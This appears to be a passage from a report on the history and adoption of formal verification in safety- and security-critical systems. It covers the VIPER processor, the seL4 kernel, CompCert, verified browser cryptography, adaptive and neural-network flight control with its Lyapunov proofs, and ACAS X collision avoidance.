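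Digital's VAX security kernel was the most serious attempt to make A1 systems common. It ran several virtual machines on one VAX computer and kept their data apart. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, by Karger, Zurko and colleagues, describes the effort to reach A1 while keeping the standard interfaces of Digital's VMS and ULTRIX-32 operating systems, so that customers could keep using their existing software. Digital cancelled the kernel in 1990, during field trials and before its evaluation was finished.

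Accounts of the decision mostly give commercial reasons: there were too few firm orders, export controls would have limited sales abroad, and the secure system lacked features that ordinary VAX systems had gained during its long development. The government had asked for A1 in its criteria but bought few A1 systems. A 1987 federal policy required agencies to have their shared systems at C2 by 1992, and C2 requires no formal methods, so suppliers following that policy had little reason to produce proofs.

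Security proofs for separation kernels did better. A separation kernel divides a computer into compartments and lets information pass between them only through approved channels. In 2005 the US National Security Agency (NSA) approved Rockwell Collins' AAMP7G processor, which does this in hardware, with a machine-checked proof as part of the evidence. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) explain in *seL4* that the proof covers a low-level design, which people compared with the processor's microcode by hand. They also report that Green Hills' Integrity kernel reached EAL6+ with a proof of a similar property. Both proofs concern one narrow property of a small system, and both systems had a defence customer who needed to handle data of different classifications on one machine.

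### What was proved about VIPER

VIPER was a 32-bit processor for weapons, aircraft and nuclear plants. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a research station of the British Ministry of Defence, designed it in the mid-1980s and kept it simple. It had no ordinary interrupts and halted whenever it detected an error.

RSRE specified VIPER at four levels. The top level described what each instruction does to the registers and memory. The "major state" level split an instruction into a sequence of events, the block level described components such as the arithmetic unit and the decoder, and the bottom level was the circuit of gates. A complete proof would have connected the instructions to the gates. Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge did most of the formal work under contract.

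| Connection | What RSRE or Cohn did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to major states | Cohn finished a machine-checked proof in 1987 | Both levels used the same symbol for the arithmetic unit, so the proof never examined the arithmetic |
| Instructions to blocks | Cohn derived the effect of every instruction on the block model | Nobody proved that these effects matched the top level |
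| Blocks to gates | RSRE simulated more than 6,000 input patterns | Nobody proved that the patterns covered every case, and RSRE checked the arithmetic unit only in 4-bit slices |

Addition is an example of this gap. At the top level, VIPER adds two 32-bit numbers by extending them, producing a 34-bit sum and keeping the lowest 32 bits. At the block level, it keeps the lowest 32 bits of a 33-bit sum. The results are fairly obviously the same, but proving this in a theorem prover requires a lemma, and nobody had built a library of lemmas about bit strings. Other cases were less obvious. Cohn stopped there, partly because money was short.

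VIPER's top-level specification omitted resets and memory time-outs, so none of the proofs covered them. The proofs therefore left much of VIPER's ability to stop safely when something went wrong unverified, although this was one of its main selling points.

One advertisement for VIPER promised "a proof that the chip conforms to" its formal specification. *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991), a review commissioned by NASA, concluded that VIPER had been verified only "in the traditional hardware engineering sense", meaning by extensive simulation and informal checks. Brock and Hunt also found that an earlier hand proof by RSRE was invalid. When Cohn tried to do the proof by machine, she discovered that the major-state specification checked whether the previous instruction was illegal instead of checking the one just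 fetched.

RSRE's project leader, John Kershaw, accepted in his foreword to the NASA report that the proof was incomplete, but he was still confident in the chip because of careful informal argument, simulation and tests of real devices. RSRE had also replaced its simulation method with a more automatic one, and in 1989 it used the new method to confirm nearly all the low-level design of a newer version. Kershaw also pointed out that, strictly, nobody can prove anything about a physical device, since devices wear out and break.

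Cohn, in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, agreed with this last point but drew a different lesson. A proof relates two models, so anyone who calls a chip "verified" should say which models and which assumptions. The errors she found were in the models, and the chips did not seem to share them. This is reassuring about the chips, but it also means that the people doing the proofs and the people building the chips were working from different documents. RSRE was already having the first chips made when she began work on the major states, and companies were advertising them before she started on the block model.

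The critics were clearly right about the advertisement, but VIPER may well have been a very good processor. Charter Technologies, which had a licence to sell VIPER products, sued the Ministry of Defence over the claims in 1991 but went out of business before a court heard the case.

Commercial chip makers took up proof because of a defect, not because an authority required it. In 1994 Intel had to replace Pentium processors that sometimes divided incorrectly, at a cost of $475 million. Intel and its rival AMD both later proved floating-point circuits correct.

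### Defence Standard 00-55

The Ministry of Defence went further than the Americans. Suppliers could ignore the Orange Book's rating, but interim Defence Standard 00-55, dated 5 April 1991, required formal methods for safety-critical software in British defence equipment. Bradley (1993), in *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55*, saw it as a mandate over a large and influential industrial sector. The standard was also controversial, and *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* describes it as a forum for the fears and aspirations of Britain's safety-critical software engineers.

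The requirement did lead to some proofs. The software company Praxis used the specification language Z and SPARK, a subset of the Ada language designed for proof, on SHOLIS, a system that helps crews land helicopters on naval ships. SHOLIS was among the first projects to try to meet the full standard at the highest level.

The retreat took over a decade:

- In August 1997 the Ministry of Defence's *Def Stan 00-55* (1997) replaced the interim version. It still called for formal methods but allowed more room for adjustment at lower integrity levels.
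- In January 2005 the ministry released a new issue of the companion standard, 00-56. As Hamilton, in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, explains, it stopped mandating specific processes and set goals instead.
- The 1997 version of 00-55 became obsolescent, and the ministry kept it only to support equipment already in service.
- The Ministry of Defence issued new versions of 00-55 in 2016 and 2021. These are about objectives, for example that the contractor must demonstrate that the safety requirements are satisfied.

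Under a goal-based standard, a supplier with a good proof can still submit it, but there is no longer a penalty for not having one. *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2020) gives some idea of how suppliers and customers weigh this up. Thomas, who co-founded Praxis, attended a meeting at NATS, the British air traffic control company, about a new system called iFACTS. Someone objected that if NATS showed its regulator formal proofs, the regulator might always want evidence that strong in future. NATS bought the system anyway, and Praxis's successor delivered it using Z and SPARK. But the objection was rational, and it can be raised against any method that is better than the current rules require.

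Official interest without a requirement led to even less adoption. The NSA asked Praxis to build Tokeneer, an experimental system to control access to a secure area, to test whether formal methods were practical. The NSA found no faults in the software and told Praxis that the team's productivity was the highest the agency had ever seen. Jones and Thomas report that Tokeneer led to no further NSA projects and no sales of the SPARK tools.

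### What the seL4 proof covers

seL4 is a microkernel, a very small operating system core that keeps programs apart and leaves almost everything else, such as files and device drivers, to ordinary programs running on top. A team at the Australian research centre NICTA and the University of New South Wales completed the proof of its C code on 29 July 2009. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language.

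The proof has the same shape as a refinement in B. At the top is an abstract specification of what each system call does. Below it is a detailed design, which the team wrote as a working prototype in the language Haskell and translated automatically into the theorem prover Isabelle. At the bottom is the C code, which programmers wrote by hand for speed. The theorem is

behaviours(C code) ⊆ behaviours(design) ⊆ behaviours(specification).

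The C code can do only what the specification allows, and the specification does not allow the kernel to crash, follow a bad pointer or get stuck in an infinite loop. This guarantee is much stronger than the absence of run-time errors that Astrée establishes, and it is also stronger than the separation property behind the Integrity certificate.

In 2009 the seL4 team assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware were correct. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later removed the need to trust the compiler by proving that the binary code matches the C. They also proved that the kernel enforces its access controls and stops programs from learning information without authorisation. Extending the proofs to newer processors and features took much longer. In 2026 the seL4 Foundation announced in *seL4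 News* that the confidentiality proof was complete for 64-bit Arm processors. It also announced that the central proof was complete on RISC-V for the version of the kernel for mixed-criticality systems, in which vital and less vital tasks share a processor. The proofs still cover only one processor core at a time.

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which nine went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse and 11 into seL4 itself. Even counting only those 11, the proof took five times as much work as the kernel, though AI-written proofs may change that ratio. The proof ran to 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C. Klein and colleagues estimated that a second kernel would need six person-years.

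Student projects and work on a version for x86 processors had turned up 16 defects before the team began verifying the C code in earnest, and the verification found another 144. Most were simple. On an Arm processor, for example, the value 0xFF means that no interrupt is active, but the code compared the value with zero in one place.

Changing a verified kernel can take a lot of work. Adding a faster way for programs to reply to each other changed less than 5% of the code but broke many invariants, and the team needed about a person-year to repair the proof. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, says that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If that holds, a kernel with a specification ten times larger would take a hundred times the effort, so verifying Linux this way would be impractical.

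### Deployed, but without a certificate

seL4 is in real use. Heiser, one of its creators, reports that it runs in national security systems and in electric cars from the Chinese manufacturer NIO, starting with the ONVO L60 in 2024. It is also in SureVoice, a system that air traffic controllers use to talk to pilots. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors* separates commercial products like these from demonstrations, which include a Boeing helicopter that professional hackers failed to take over in flight even after the organisers gave them access to one of its virtual machines.

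NIO reported in 2024 that more than 600,000 of its vehicles ran its SkyOS software. That figure includes versions with kernels other than seL4; NIO had been shipping those versions since 2022. It listed safety certification of the seL4 version as future work.

No public certificate appears to be based on the seL4 proofs. The seL4 Foundation argues that the proofs exceed the requirements of DO-178C for level A software, of the top level of the automotive safety standard ISO 26262, and of EAL7, but it names no certificate that seL4 holds. It also says it knows of nobody who has yet qualified Isabelle for a DO-178C project. Security agencies may have approved classified or restricted systems based on the proofs. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, worked with Australia's defence science agency to develop a device that shows networks of different classifications on one screen, and an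 approval of that kind of product could easily have relied on the proofs.

L4Re, a competitor to seL4 from the same broad family of microkernels, has no proof like seL4's. It still received a European security certificate on 16 April 2026 (ENISA, *EUCC-3087-2026-04-0003*, 2026). seL4 has no such certificate. BSI (2026), the German security office, gives the level of L4Re's certificate as EAL4+, which does not require formal models.

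A Common Criteria evaluation covers six classes of evidence, and proofs help mainly with one of them, development. The developer still has to pay for the others, which include tests, vulnerability assessment and control of the product's life cycle. Klein and colleagues quote an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line of code for EAL6, which would come to $87 million for seL4. The part of seL4's proof that was new in 2009 links the design to the code, and even EAL7 lets a developer do that step informally.

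In 2026 the seL4 developers audited code that the proofs do not cover, and made security-relevant fixes in the next release. The AI company Anthropic reported some of the problems. An evaluator would have been right to insist on conventional evidence for that code.

Heiser thinks usability was the main obstacle. seL4 provides no files, networking or device drivers, and most successful users either worked closely with its creators or hired their graduates. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) describes a separate problem for certifiers in the outline of a panel discussion: companies won't invest in the tools without a market, the market won't grow without a mandate, and authorities won't mandate tools that are still immature. Usability and the lack of a mandate probably both mattered. Better software on top of seL4 would help a car maker adopt it, but would not give anyone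 a reason to submit seL4's proofs to an authority.

The European Union may soon give suppliers a weak incentive to use formal verification. Its Cyber Resilience Act applies in full from December 2027, and products that follow the accompanying standards are presumed to comply. June Andronick, who leads the verification company Proofcraft, proposed adding formal verification to the draft standard for operating systems in three places, and the committee accepted all three. Under the earlier draft, the maker of a verified kernel would also have had to produce weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors. The standard is not final, and it would recognise proofs without requiring every supplier to write them.

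### CompCert

CompCert is the proved C compiler that applicants under DO-333 can use to carry a property from source code down to machine code. Its main author, Xavier Leroy of the French institute Inria, first published the proof in 2006. The theorem says that if the compiler produces machine code *M* from a program *S*, and *S* has no undefined behaviour, then

behaviours(*M*) ⊆ behaviours(*S*).

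If engineers have proved that the tank controller's source code always commands the valve to close at 90 cm, the compiled program will do so too.

The theorem's guarantee covers only programs without undefined behaviour, meaning operations for which the C language sets no rules, such as writing past the end of an array. An analysis like Astrée's can rule out most undefined behaviour, so it complements the compiler well. The theorem also applies only when compilation succeeds, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it.

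CompCert translates C to assembly language in a series of passes. Each pass has its own proof, and together the proofs cover the whole translation. For some difficult steps, Leroy's team did not prove the algorithm itself correct. To choose which variables to keep in the processor's registers, for example, the compiler runs an unproved program, and a small proved checker accepts or rejects the result. The proofs do not cover the assembler, the linker or the processor.

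Independent testing provides good evidence that CompCert's proof works. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs. They found a few in the parts of CompCert that had no proof at the time, but about six years of processor time revealed no case of wrong code in the proved parts.

The first regulated product to use CompCert seems to have been a control unit from the German engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen, for diesel generators that supply emergency power to nuclear plants. It was approved in about 2017. MTU combined CompCert's correctness proof with conventional tests for the parts the proof did not cover. The compiler offered commercial as well as safety benefits. Makers of critical systems often switch off a compiler's optimisations so that people can trace each piece of machine code back to the source,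 which slows the program. With CompCert, they can keep the optimisations and still justify the result.

### Browsers did not have to ask

Web browsers use cryptography that has to be both fast and exactly right. One common scheme, Curve25519, does arithmetic modulo *p* = 2²⁵⁵ − 19. The numbers are too large for a 64-bit processor, so programmers split each into five pieces of about 51 bits:

*x* = *x*₀ + 2⁵¹*x*₁ + 2¹⁰²*x*₂ + 2¹⁵³*x*₃ + 2²⁰⁴*x*₄.

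In a multiplication, the term *x*₁*y*₄ comes with a factor of 2²⁵⁵, which equals 19 modulo *p*, so the program adds 19*x*₁*y*₄ to the lowest piece. Carrying from one piece to the next is slow, so programmers postpone it as long as they can. If they wait too long, a piece overflows, perhaps for so few inputs that random tests would never find one. A proof can show that no piece ever overflows and that the result is always correct modulo *p*.

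In November 2017, Mozilla shipped Firefox 57 with formally verified code from HACL*, a library by researchers at Inria and Microsoft. They had published their first paper on it only the year before. Google followed in March 2018 with Chrome 65, which used arithmetic code that a program from MIT had generated along with a proof of its correctness. The main paper on the MIT program came out in 2019, when hundreds of millions of people were already using the code.

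| Proof | Published | First known use in an ordinary product | First public approval that relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 2006 | About 2017 | About 2017 |
| seL4 | 2009 | 2024 or earlier | None |
| HACL* code for Curve25519 | 2016 | 2017 | Not needed |

The authorities explain only part of the difference, since seL4 took up to 15 years to reach a mass-produced car even though no authority examined its proofs. The HACL* code that Mozilla adopted was a few hundred lines long and had an exact mathematical specification. It replaced an existing, slower routine without any change to the rest of the browser, whereas users who adopt a new kernel must rebuild everything that runs on it. Approval matters most for a drop-in part like a compiler, which an engine maker could otherwise have adopted as easily as Mozilla adopted HACL*.

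### Entries in the record

The record counts methods, so it lists VIPER under proofs of processors and seL4 under proofs of kernels. Each method's start date is the date of its earliest published work. For compilers, this is a 1967 proof about a toy compiler for arithmetic expressions, which gives a lag of about 50 years. The lag is about 11 years if measured from CompCert's first publication.

The VAX kernel and VIPER were abandoned as products, but other teams continued with the methods, so neither method counts as abandoned. The entry for processors covers only proofs that a whole processor implements its instruction set, so it excludes the narrower proof for the AAMP7G.

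As with SACEM in Paris, it is unclear whether the navy's acceptance of SHOLIS depended on the SPARK proofs. If it did, program proof reached certified deployment several years before the A380. The count excludes verified browser cryptography because no authority approved it, although it would be one of the fastest entries.

| Method | First published | First certified deployment | Lag in years | Stage in December 2026 |
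|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design proof of a multilevel security policy (A1) | 1973 | About 1985, SCOMP | 12? | 4, accepted |
| Proof of separation between compartments | 1981 | 2005, AAMP7G | 24 | 4, accepted |
| Proof that a processor implements its instruction set | 1983? | None evident | 43 and still open | 3, tried on real hardware |
| Proof of a kernel's code (seL4) | 1979? | None public | 47 and still open | 3, though in commercial use |
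| Verified compiler (CompCert) | 1967 | About 2017?, MTU engine control | 50? | 4, accepted |
| Verified cryptographic code | 2016 or earlier | Not applicable | Not applicable | In routine use, but outside the count |

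## Adaptive and neural-network flight controllers: what was flown and what was approved

The proofs described so far concern programs and circuits that stay the same after approval. An adaptive flight controller changes its own parameters in flight, which may let it cope with a jammed control surface or an aircraft that its designers modelled badly. Engineers have flown such controllers since the 1960s and have had general stability proofs for them since about 1980. But Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, found no commercial deployment of truly adaptive flight control and blamed the certification process. A 2016 study for the FAA found the same gap in civil aviation. Guided bombs are the most likely exception.

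### How an adaptive law works

Suppose an aircraft's roll rate *x*, in degrees per second, follows

d*x*/d*t* = *ax* + *u*,

where *u* is the controller's command and *a* is a number that nobody knows exactly. If *a* is positive, the aircraft is unstable and a small roll grows. The designers choose a reference model, an ideal aircraft whose roll rate *x*ₘ settles smoothly after each pilot command *r*:

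d*x*ₘ/d*t* = −*mx*ₘ + *r*, with *m* positive.

The controller applies *u* = −*kx* + *r*. With the gain *k** = *a* + *m*, the real aircraft would behave exactly like the model. The designers cannot calculate *k** without knowing *a*, so the controller adjusts *k* all the time, using the tracking error *e* = *x* − *x*ₘ:

d*k*/d*t* = *γex*.

This is the adaptive law, and *γ* sets how fast the controller learns. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a measure of how far the system is from the ideal:

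*V* = *e*² + (*k* − *k**)²/*γ*.

Differentiating *V* gives d*V*/d*t* = −2*me*², because the designers chose the adaptive law so that the two terms containing *k* − *k** cancel. *V* can therefore never grow. If *a* is 1 and *m* is 2, then *k** is 3. A controller that starts with *k* = 0 and no tracking error starts with *V* = 9/*γ*, so its error can never exceed 3/√*γ*. In theory, faster learning (a larger *γ*) always lowers this limit, from 1 degree per second at *γ* = 9 to 0.1 degrees per second at *γ* = 900.

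Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, point out that the error can go to zero without *k* reaching *k**. The controller finds the true value only if the commands vary enough. In a neural-network version, the network's weights take the place of *k*. The same kind of proof works if only the last layer of weights changes in flight, but becomes very difficult if the inner layers change too.

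### Where the assumptions fail

The roll example assumes that there are no gusts, that the control surfaces respond immediately and fully, and that some *k** exists. When the pilot commands nothing and the model is at rest, *e* equals *x* and the adaptive law becomes d*k*/d*t* = *γx*², which is never negative. Every gust then raises the gain, and nothing lowers it. A large gain is harmless in the equations, but real control surfaces respond late, and a large gain combined with this delay produces growing oscillations.

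Designers can make the gain leak back towards a safe value, confine it to a range, or stop the learning while the error is small. The proof then usually guarantees that the error stays bounded, but no longer that it disappears. Annaswamy and Fradkov say that airframe bending and time delays are harder to handle. Actuator limits also weaken the proof for unstable aircraft, which most need the controller. With these limits, the proof still holds from any starting point if the aircraft is stable by itself, but only within some region around normal flight if it is not.

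*Adaptive Flight Control of Missiles* (Fisher and Ridgely, 2020) describes more problems from work at the missile maker Raytheon. To climb, a missile with tail fins first pushes its tail down, so it briefly accelerates downward. Standard adaptive laws cannot handle this. Engineers can feed the controller a calculated acceleration for a point further forward, where this does not happen. In one of Raytheon's simulations, the calculated acceleration followed the model well while the missile's actual acceleration oscillated badly.

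### The X-15

The MH-96, the adaptive controller on NASA's X-15 rocket plane, had no stability proof. It raised its gain until the loop that moved the control surfaces was on the edge of oscillating, and lowered the gain when it detected too much oscillation. Orr and VanZwieten report in *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles* that it flew successfully more than 60 times and that pilots thought the aircraft handled much better with it.

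Only one of the X-15s had the MH-96 adaptive controller. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* recounts how that aircraft went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly Mach 5 on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Large pilot inputs had saturated the analogue circuit that detected oscillation, so the MH-96 failed to lower its gain when it should have, which contributed to the loss. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky later reproduced the controller's behaviour in a detailed simulation and offered a "provably correct" replacement in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*.

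The accident provides little evidence about proofs because no proof existed. It is also a doubtful explanation for the decline of adaptive control. Orr and VanZwieten attribute the decline to digital computers, which let engineers simulate an aircraft accurately and store fixed gains for each speed and altitude in a table.

### Neural networks on an F-15

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System put neural networks on a heavily modified F-15 fighter. The first generation flew in 1999 and 2003. In the second, a conventional controller used a model of the aircraft to calculate which control-surface movements should produce the desired response, and a neural network corrected for the model's errors. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* reports that this network first learned in real time, under deliberately introduced failures, in 2006.

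The engineers simulated two kinds of failure. In one, they made the aircraft less stable by changing how the small wings near its nose responded. In the other, they froze one of the two horizontal tail surfaces, so a pitch command had half its usual effect and also rolled the aircraft. Pilots then flew in formation and tracked another aircraft, with and without the network. The project team wanted to show that the network improved handling quality by one full level during a simulated failure.

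The network improved the stability margins in the first failure, but the aircraft was more stable than predicted, so the test was milder than planned. Bosworth, who worked on the project, reports that the network's weights moved in the right direction and that turbulence did not upset the learning. With the frozen tail surface, however, adaptation introduced a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses amplify each other. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, gives the full account of this test.

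The oscillation exposed a gap in the stability argument, which treats the pilot's command *r* as an outside input. A real pilot reacts to the aircraft, so *r* depends on *x*, and the pilot and the network learn at the same time.

NASA allowed the F-15 to fly with neural networks only in a limited range of speeds and altitudes, and the system disengaged automatically during some very aggressive manoeuvres. Clearance for such flights permits experiments but does not approve a product. NASA planned its next adaptive research for an F/A-18, and no production aircraft is known to have adopted the F-15's networks.

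### L1 adaptive control

The pilot-induced oscillation on the F-15 is an example of a general problem that the control theorist Brian Anderson described in 2005, in a passage Naira Hovakimyan quotes in lecture slides. He warned that instability can arise when a controller learns about as fast as the aircraft responds. L1 adaptive control, which Hovakimyan helped to invent, is meant to avoid this. The estimator learns as fast as the computer allows, but a filter lets only the slower part of the correction reach the control surfaces. This leaves some errors uncancelled, but in return the controller is proven to tolerate some delay however fast it learns.

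Hovakimyan (2012), in *L1 Adaptive Control and its Transition to Aerospace Applications*, reports NASA's 2010 trials on a 5.5% scale airliner model with a two-metre wingspan. In one test, the engineers added more and more delay until the model rolled back and forth at 20 degrees per second. The controller tolerated an extra 125 milliseconds of delay. The model's motions are about four times as fast as those of the full-size aircraft, so this corresponds to roughly half a second on an airliner.

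The engineers also used the model's control surfaces to make it less stable and asked the pilot to land it from an offset position. The pilot rated each landing from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable).

| Condition of the aircraft | Stick linked directly to the surfaces | L1 controller |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 3 |
| Neutrally stable | 10 | 5 |
| Unstable | No rating | 7 |

These results are impressive, but the comparison favours L1 because the alternative had no automatic stabilisation, whereas a modern airliner has a well-designed fixed controller. Gregory, Gadient and Lavretsky, in *Flight Test of Composite Model Reference Adaptive Control (CMRAC) Augmentation*, describe a fairer test of a rival method, in which the team flew the same kind of model with a good fixed controller, with and without an adaptive addition.

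L1 is still being developed for use in products. Lockheed Martin (2026) describes it as a "bolt-on subsystem" that the company has demonstrated with pilots in a simulator, and also lists a flight test evaluation.

### Guided bombs and a Moon rocket

The best evidence that an adaptive controller has entered regular service on anything that flies comes from the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a Boeing kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one. A chart by Boeing's Kevin Wise, which Hovakimyan reproduces, marks the company's adaptive control for munitions as "in production". The 2016 study for the FAA also lists JDAM production among the uses of adaptive control.

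The US Air Force and Navy, which buy JDAM, decide whether to accept it; the FAA does not approve bombs. It is unclear which office accepted the adaptive controller, and whether it relied on a stability proof, simulations or test drops. Test drops could easily have been enough, because a bomb carries no crew and the manufacturer can afford to drop many of them. Each bomb also flies only once, for a minute or so, which gives the controller's gains little time to drift. Adaptive controllers usually stay experimental, and JDAM's is an exception, but it may still be true that nobody has used a proof to gain approval for one.

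Raytheon has tested adaptive control on missiles too. Its engineers deliberately designed the basic controller for the wrong airframe, which made the missile unstable, and switched on the adaptive part in flight. Fisher and Ridgely report that the adaptive part learned accurately when the manoeuvres were varied enough, but they do not mention any missile in service that uses it. They hope adaptive control will reduce the testing needed before production, so Raytheon has a financial motive for using it, as Airbus had for unit proof.

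NASA's Space Launch System (SLS), the rocket for its Moon missions, is another possible exception. *Adaptive Augmenting Control Flight Characterization Experiment on an F/A-18* describes an adaptive algorithm as part of the rocket's baseline design. The algorithm descends from the MH-96, but it multiplies a conventional controller's output by a factor that stays within fixed limits. For example, if ordinary analysis shows that the rocket remains stable until its gain doubles, the designers might let the factor range from 0.5 to 2.

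Orr and VanZwieten, who designed the algorithm, wanted engineers to be able to relate it to the stability margins they already use for flight certification, without needing "an extensive and rigorous theory". They thought many academic designs looked like a black box to the engineers who had to accept the risk. SLS first flew in November 2022. Even if the adaptive part was active, its acceptance probably depended on conventional stability margins, simulation and the F/A-18 flight tests that NASA (2015) reports.

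### The requirements that adaptive software could not meet

*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study by NASA and Honeywell for the FAA, checked an example adaptive flight controller against the objectives of DO-178B and DO-178C. It identified two basic difficulties, and the roll controller has both.

Suppose a tester sets *x* to 10 and *r* to 0. The correct command is −10*k*, which is −30 if *k* is 3 and −32 if *k* is 3.2. Because *k* depends on everything that has happened since take-off, the tester cannot know the expected result in advance. The tester can set *k* by hand, but that tests only one of infinitely many possible controllers. Running every line of the code does not test the others, since the lines are the same for every *k*.

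Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that testers had no way to sort the learned states into a few classes so that one test could represent a whole class, and no way to measure how many of those states their tests had covered.

The proposed solution relies heavily on formal methods. The applicant would prove that the adaptation is stable and converges, confine each parameter to a verified range, and stop the controller from learning when its inputs contain only noise. A monitor would switch to a fallback if anything left its range. The team thought this could fit within the existing rules, with DO-178C and its supplements in place of DO-178B. But some of the analysis tools did not exist, and the team ran out of resources before it worked through every objective. It recommended trying the approach on a real system.

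Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, was less optimistic about standards such as DO-178B, which work well in conservative fields because they build on long experience. Adaptive control has little such experience. Rushby preferred a safety case, an explicit argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe.

None of these studies describes an authority rejecting a finished proof, probably because no applicant for a civil certificate submitted one. Annaswamy and Fradkov suggest that demand was also limited, because many applications do not need a controller that retunes itself in real time. But certification clearly mattered, since the Swedish company ASEA was already selling adaptive controllers in the 1980s as ordinary industrial products, which need no flight certificate.

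### Networks frozen before approval

Most of these difficulties disappear if the learning stops before approval. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a fuel gauge developed by Goodrich and Barron Associates. Fuel tanks have awkward shapes, so a conventional gauge looks up its sensor readings in a very large table. The companies trained a small neural network on data from the same detailed model that would have produced the table, checked it against separate data, and then fixed its weights. They showed by analysis that the output could not jump to a wildly different value between the points they had tested.

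After that, the gauge was a fixed function, and a tester could write down the expected output for every input. Engineers still could not trace a requirement to particular weights, one of the problems regulators have to address in their newer rules for learned components. Wilkinson and colleagues do not name an aircraft in service that uses the gauge.

### Entries in the record

The MH-96 flew on a real vehicle but had no proof, so it is not counted here. In *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, Thompson and Welsh describe the adaptive systems flight-tested up to about 1970 as experimental or prototype.

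Adaptive control with a Lyapunov proof is at stage 3. It would move to stage 4 if the Air Force or Navy relied on the proof for JDAM. The F-15's networks have a separate entry because stability proofs for neural networks came later, in about 1992. L1 also has its own entry because its guarantee about delay is a different property. Research on all three continues, so they count as censored cases rather than abandoned ones.

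The count excludes the SLS algorithm because its designers chose not to depend on a proof. The table omits the fuel gauge because it has no clear publication date or known product.

| Method | First published | First certified deployment | Lag in years | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive control with a Lyapunov proof | 1980 or earlier | None evident? | 46 or more and still open? | 3, though in military production |
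| Neural-network adaptive control with a Lyapunov proof | 1992? | None evident | 34? and still open | 3, tried on an F-15 |
| L1 adaptive control | 2006? | None evident | 20? and still open | 3, tried on a small-scale aircraft |
| Gain adjustment at the edge of oscillation (MH-96) | About 1960 | Not applicable | Not applicable | Flown, but outside the count |
| Adaptive gain within conventional margins (SLS) | 2012? | Not applicable | Not applicable | In the rocket's design, but outside the count |

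## Aircraft collision avoidance: proofs about tables and neural networks

The fuel gauge from Goodrich and Barron Associates replaced a large table with a small frozen network. Engineers proposed the same replacement for ACAS X, a family of systems that tell a pilot or an uncrewed aircraft how to avoid another aircraft. Computer scientists have since used the resulting networks as a test case for verification and proved theorems about them. But the networks stayed prototypes, and even the table-based version of ACAS X has seen little use outside the laboratory. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reported in spring 2026 that the FAA had yet to certify a commercial version for fixed-wing aircraft.

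### How ACAS X computes its advisories

Airliners carry TCAS II, whose fixed rules date largely from the 1980s. Once a second it checks for a hazard, chooses between a climb and a descent, and sets a rate. The risk of midair collisions has fallen by 90% since Congress required such equipment in 1987, partly because of this system. But TCAS raises nuisance alerts, and pilots follow only 65% of its instructions to climb and 70% of those to descend.

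ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of costs, which engineers compute in advance from a Markov decision process. In such a model, the next state of an encounter depends only on the present state, the advisory and chance. The cost of issuing advisory *a* in state *s* is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × min *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *c* is the immediate cost, *P* is the probability that the next state will be *s*′, and the minimum is the cost of the best advisory in that state. The sum covers every possible next state. A program starts at the moment when the two aircraft are closest and works backwards.

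Suppose a collision has a penalty of 100 and an alert has a penalty of 1. In state A, one second before the closest approach, the chance of a collision is 10% if the pilot does nothing and 1% if the pilot climbs. The expected penalty is 0.1 × 100 = 10 for doing nothing and 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 2 for climbing, so the best advisory is to climb. In state B, the chance of a collision if the pilot does nothing is 0.5%. The expected penalty is then 0.5, which is less than the penalty for an alert, so it is better not to issue one.

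One second earlier, the aircraft is in a state that leads to A with probability 30% and to B with probability 70% if the pilot does nothing. The expected cost of waiting is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.95, still slightly less than the cost of an alert, so ACAS X would wait. It avoids many unnecessary alerts through calculations like this. The Air Current reports that ACAS X has 65% fewer nuisance alerts and a 20% lower risk of collision than TCAS.

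ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, issues only vertical advisories. ACAS Xu, for large uncrewed aircraft, can also command turns. Its horizontal logic has five options: "clear of conflict", weak left and right turns of 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns of 3 degrees per second.

### A proof about the table

A table can be optimal for its model and still allow some collisions, because the optimization balances preventing collisions against limiting alerts and doesn't account for anything the model leaves out. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues studied the vertical advisories with a theorem prover for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues describe the aim of that study as finding regions of the input space in which collisions cannot occur.

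A simplified version shows what such a region looks like. Two aircraft are at the same altitude and *d* feet apart, and they approach each other at *c* feet per second. The intruder flies level while the other aircraft climbs at *w* feet per second. If a near collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, the climb is safe whenever

*w*(*d* − 500)/*c* ≥ 100.

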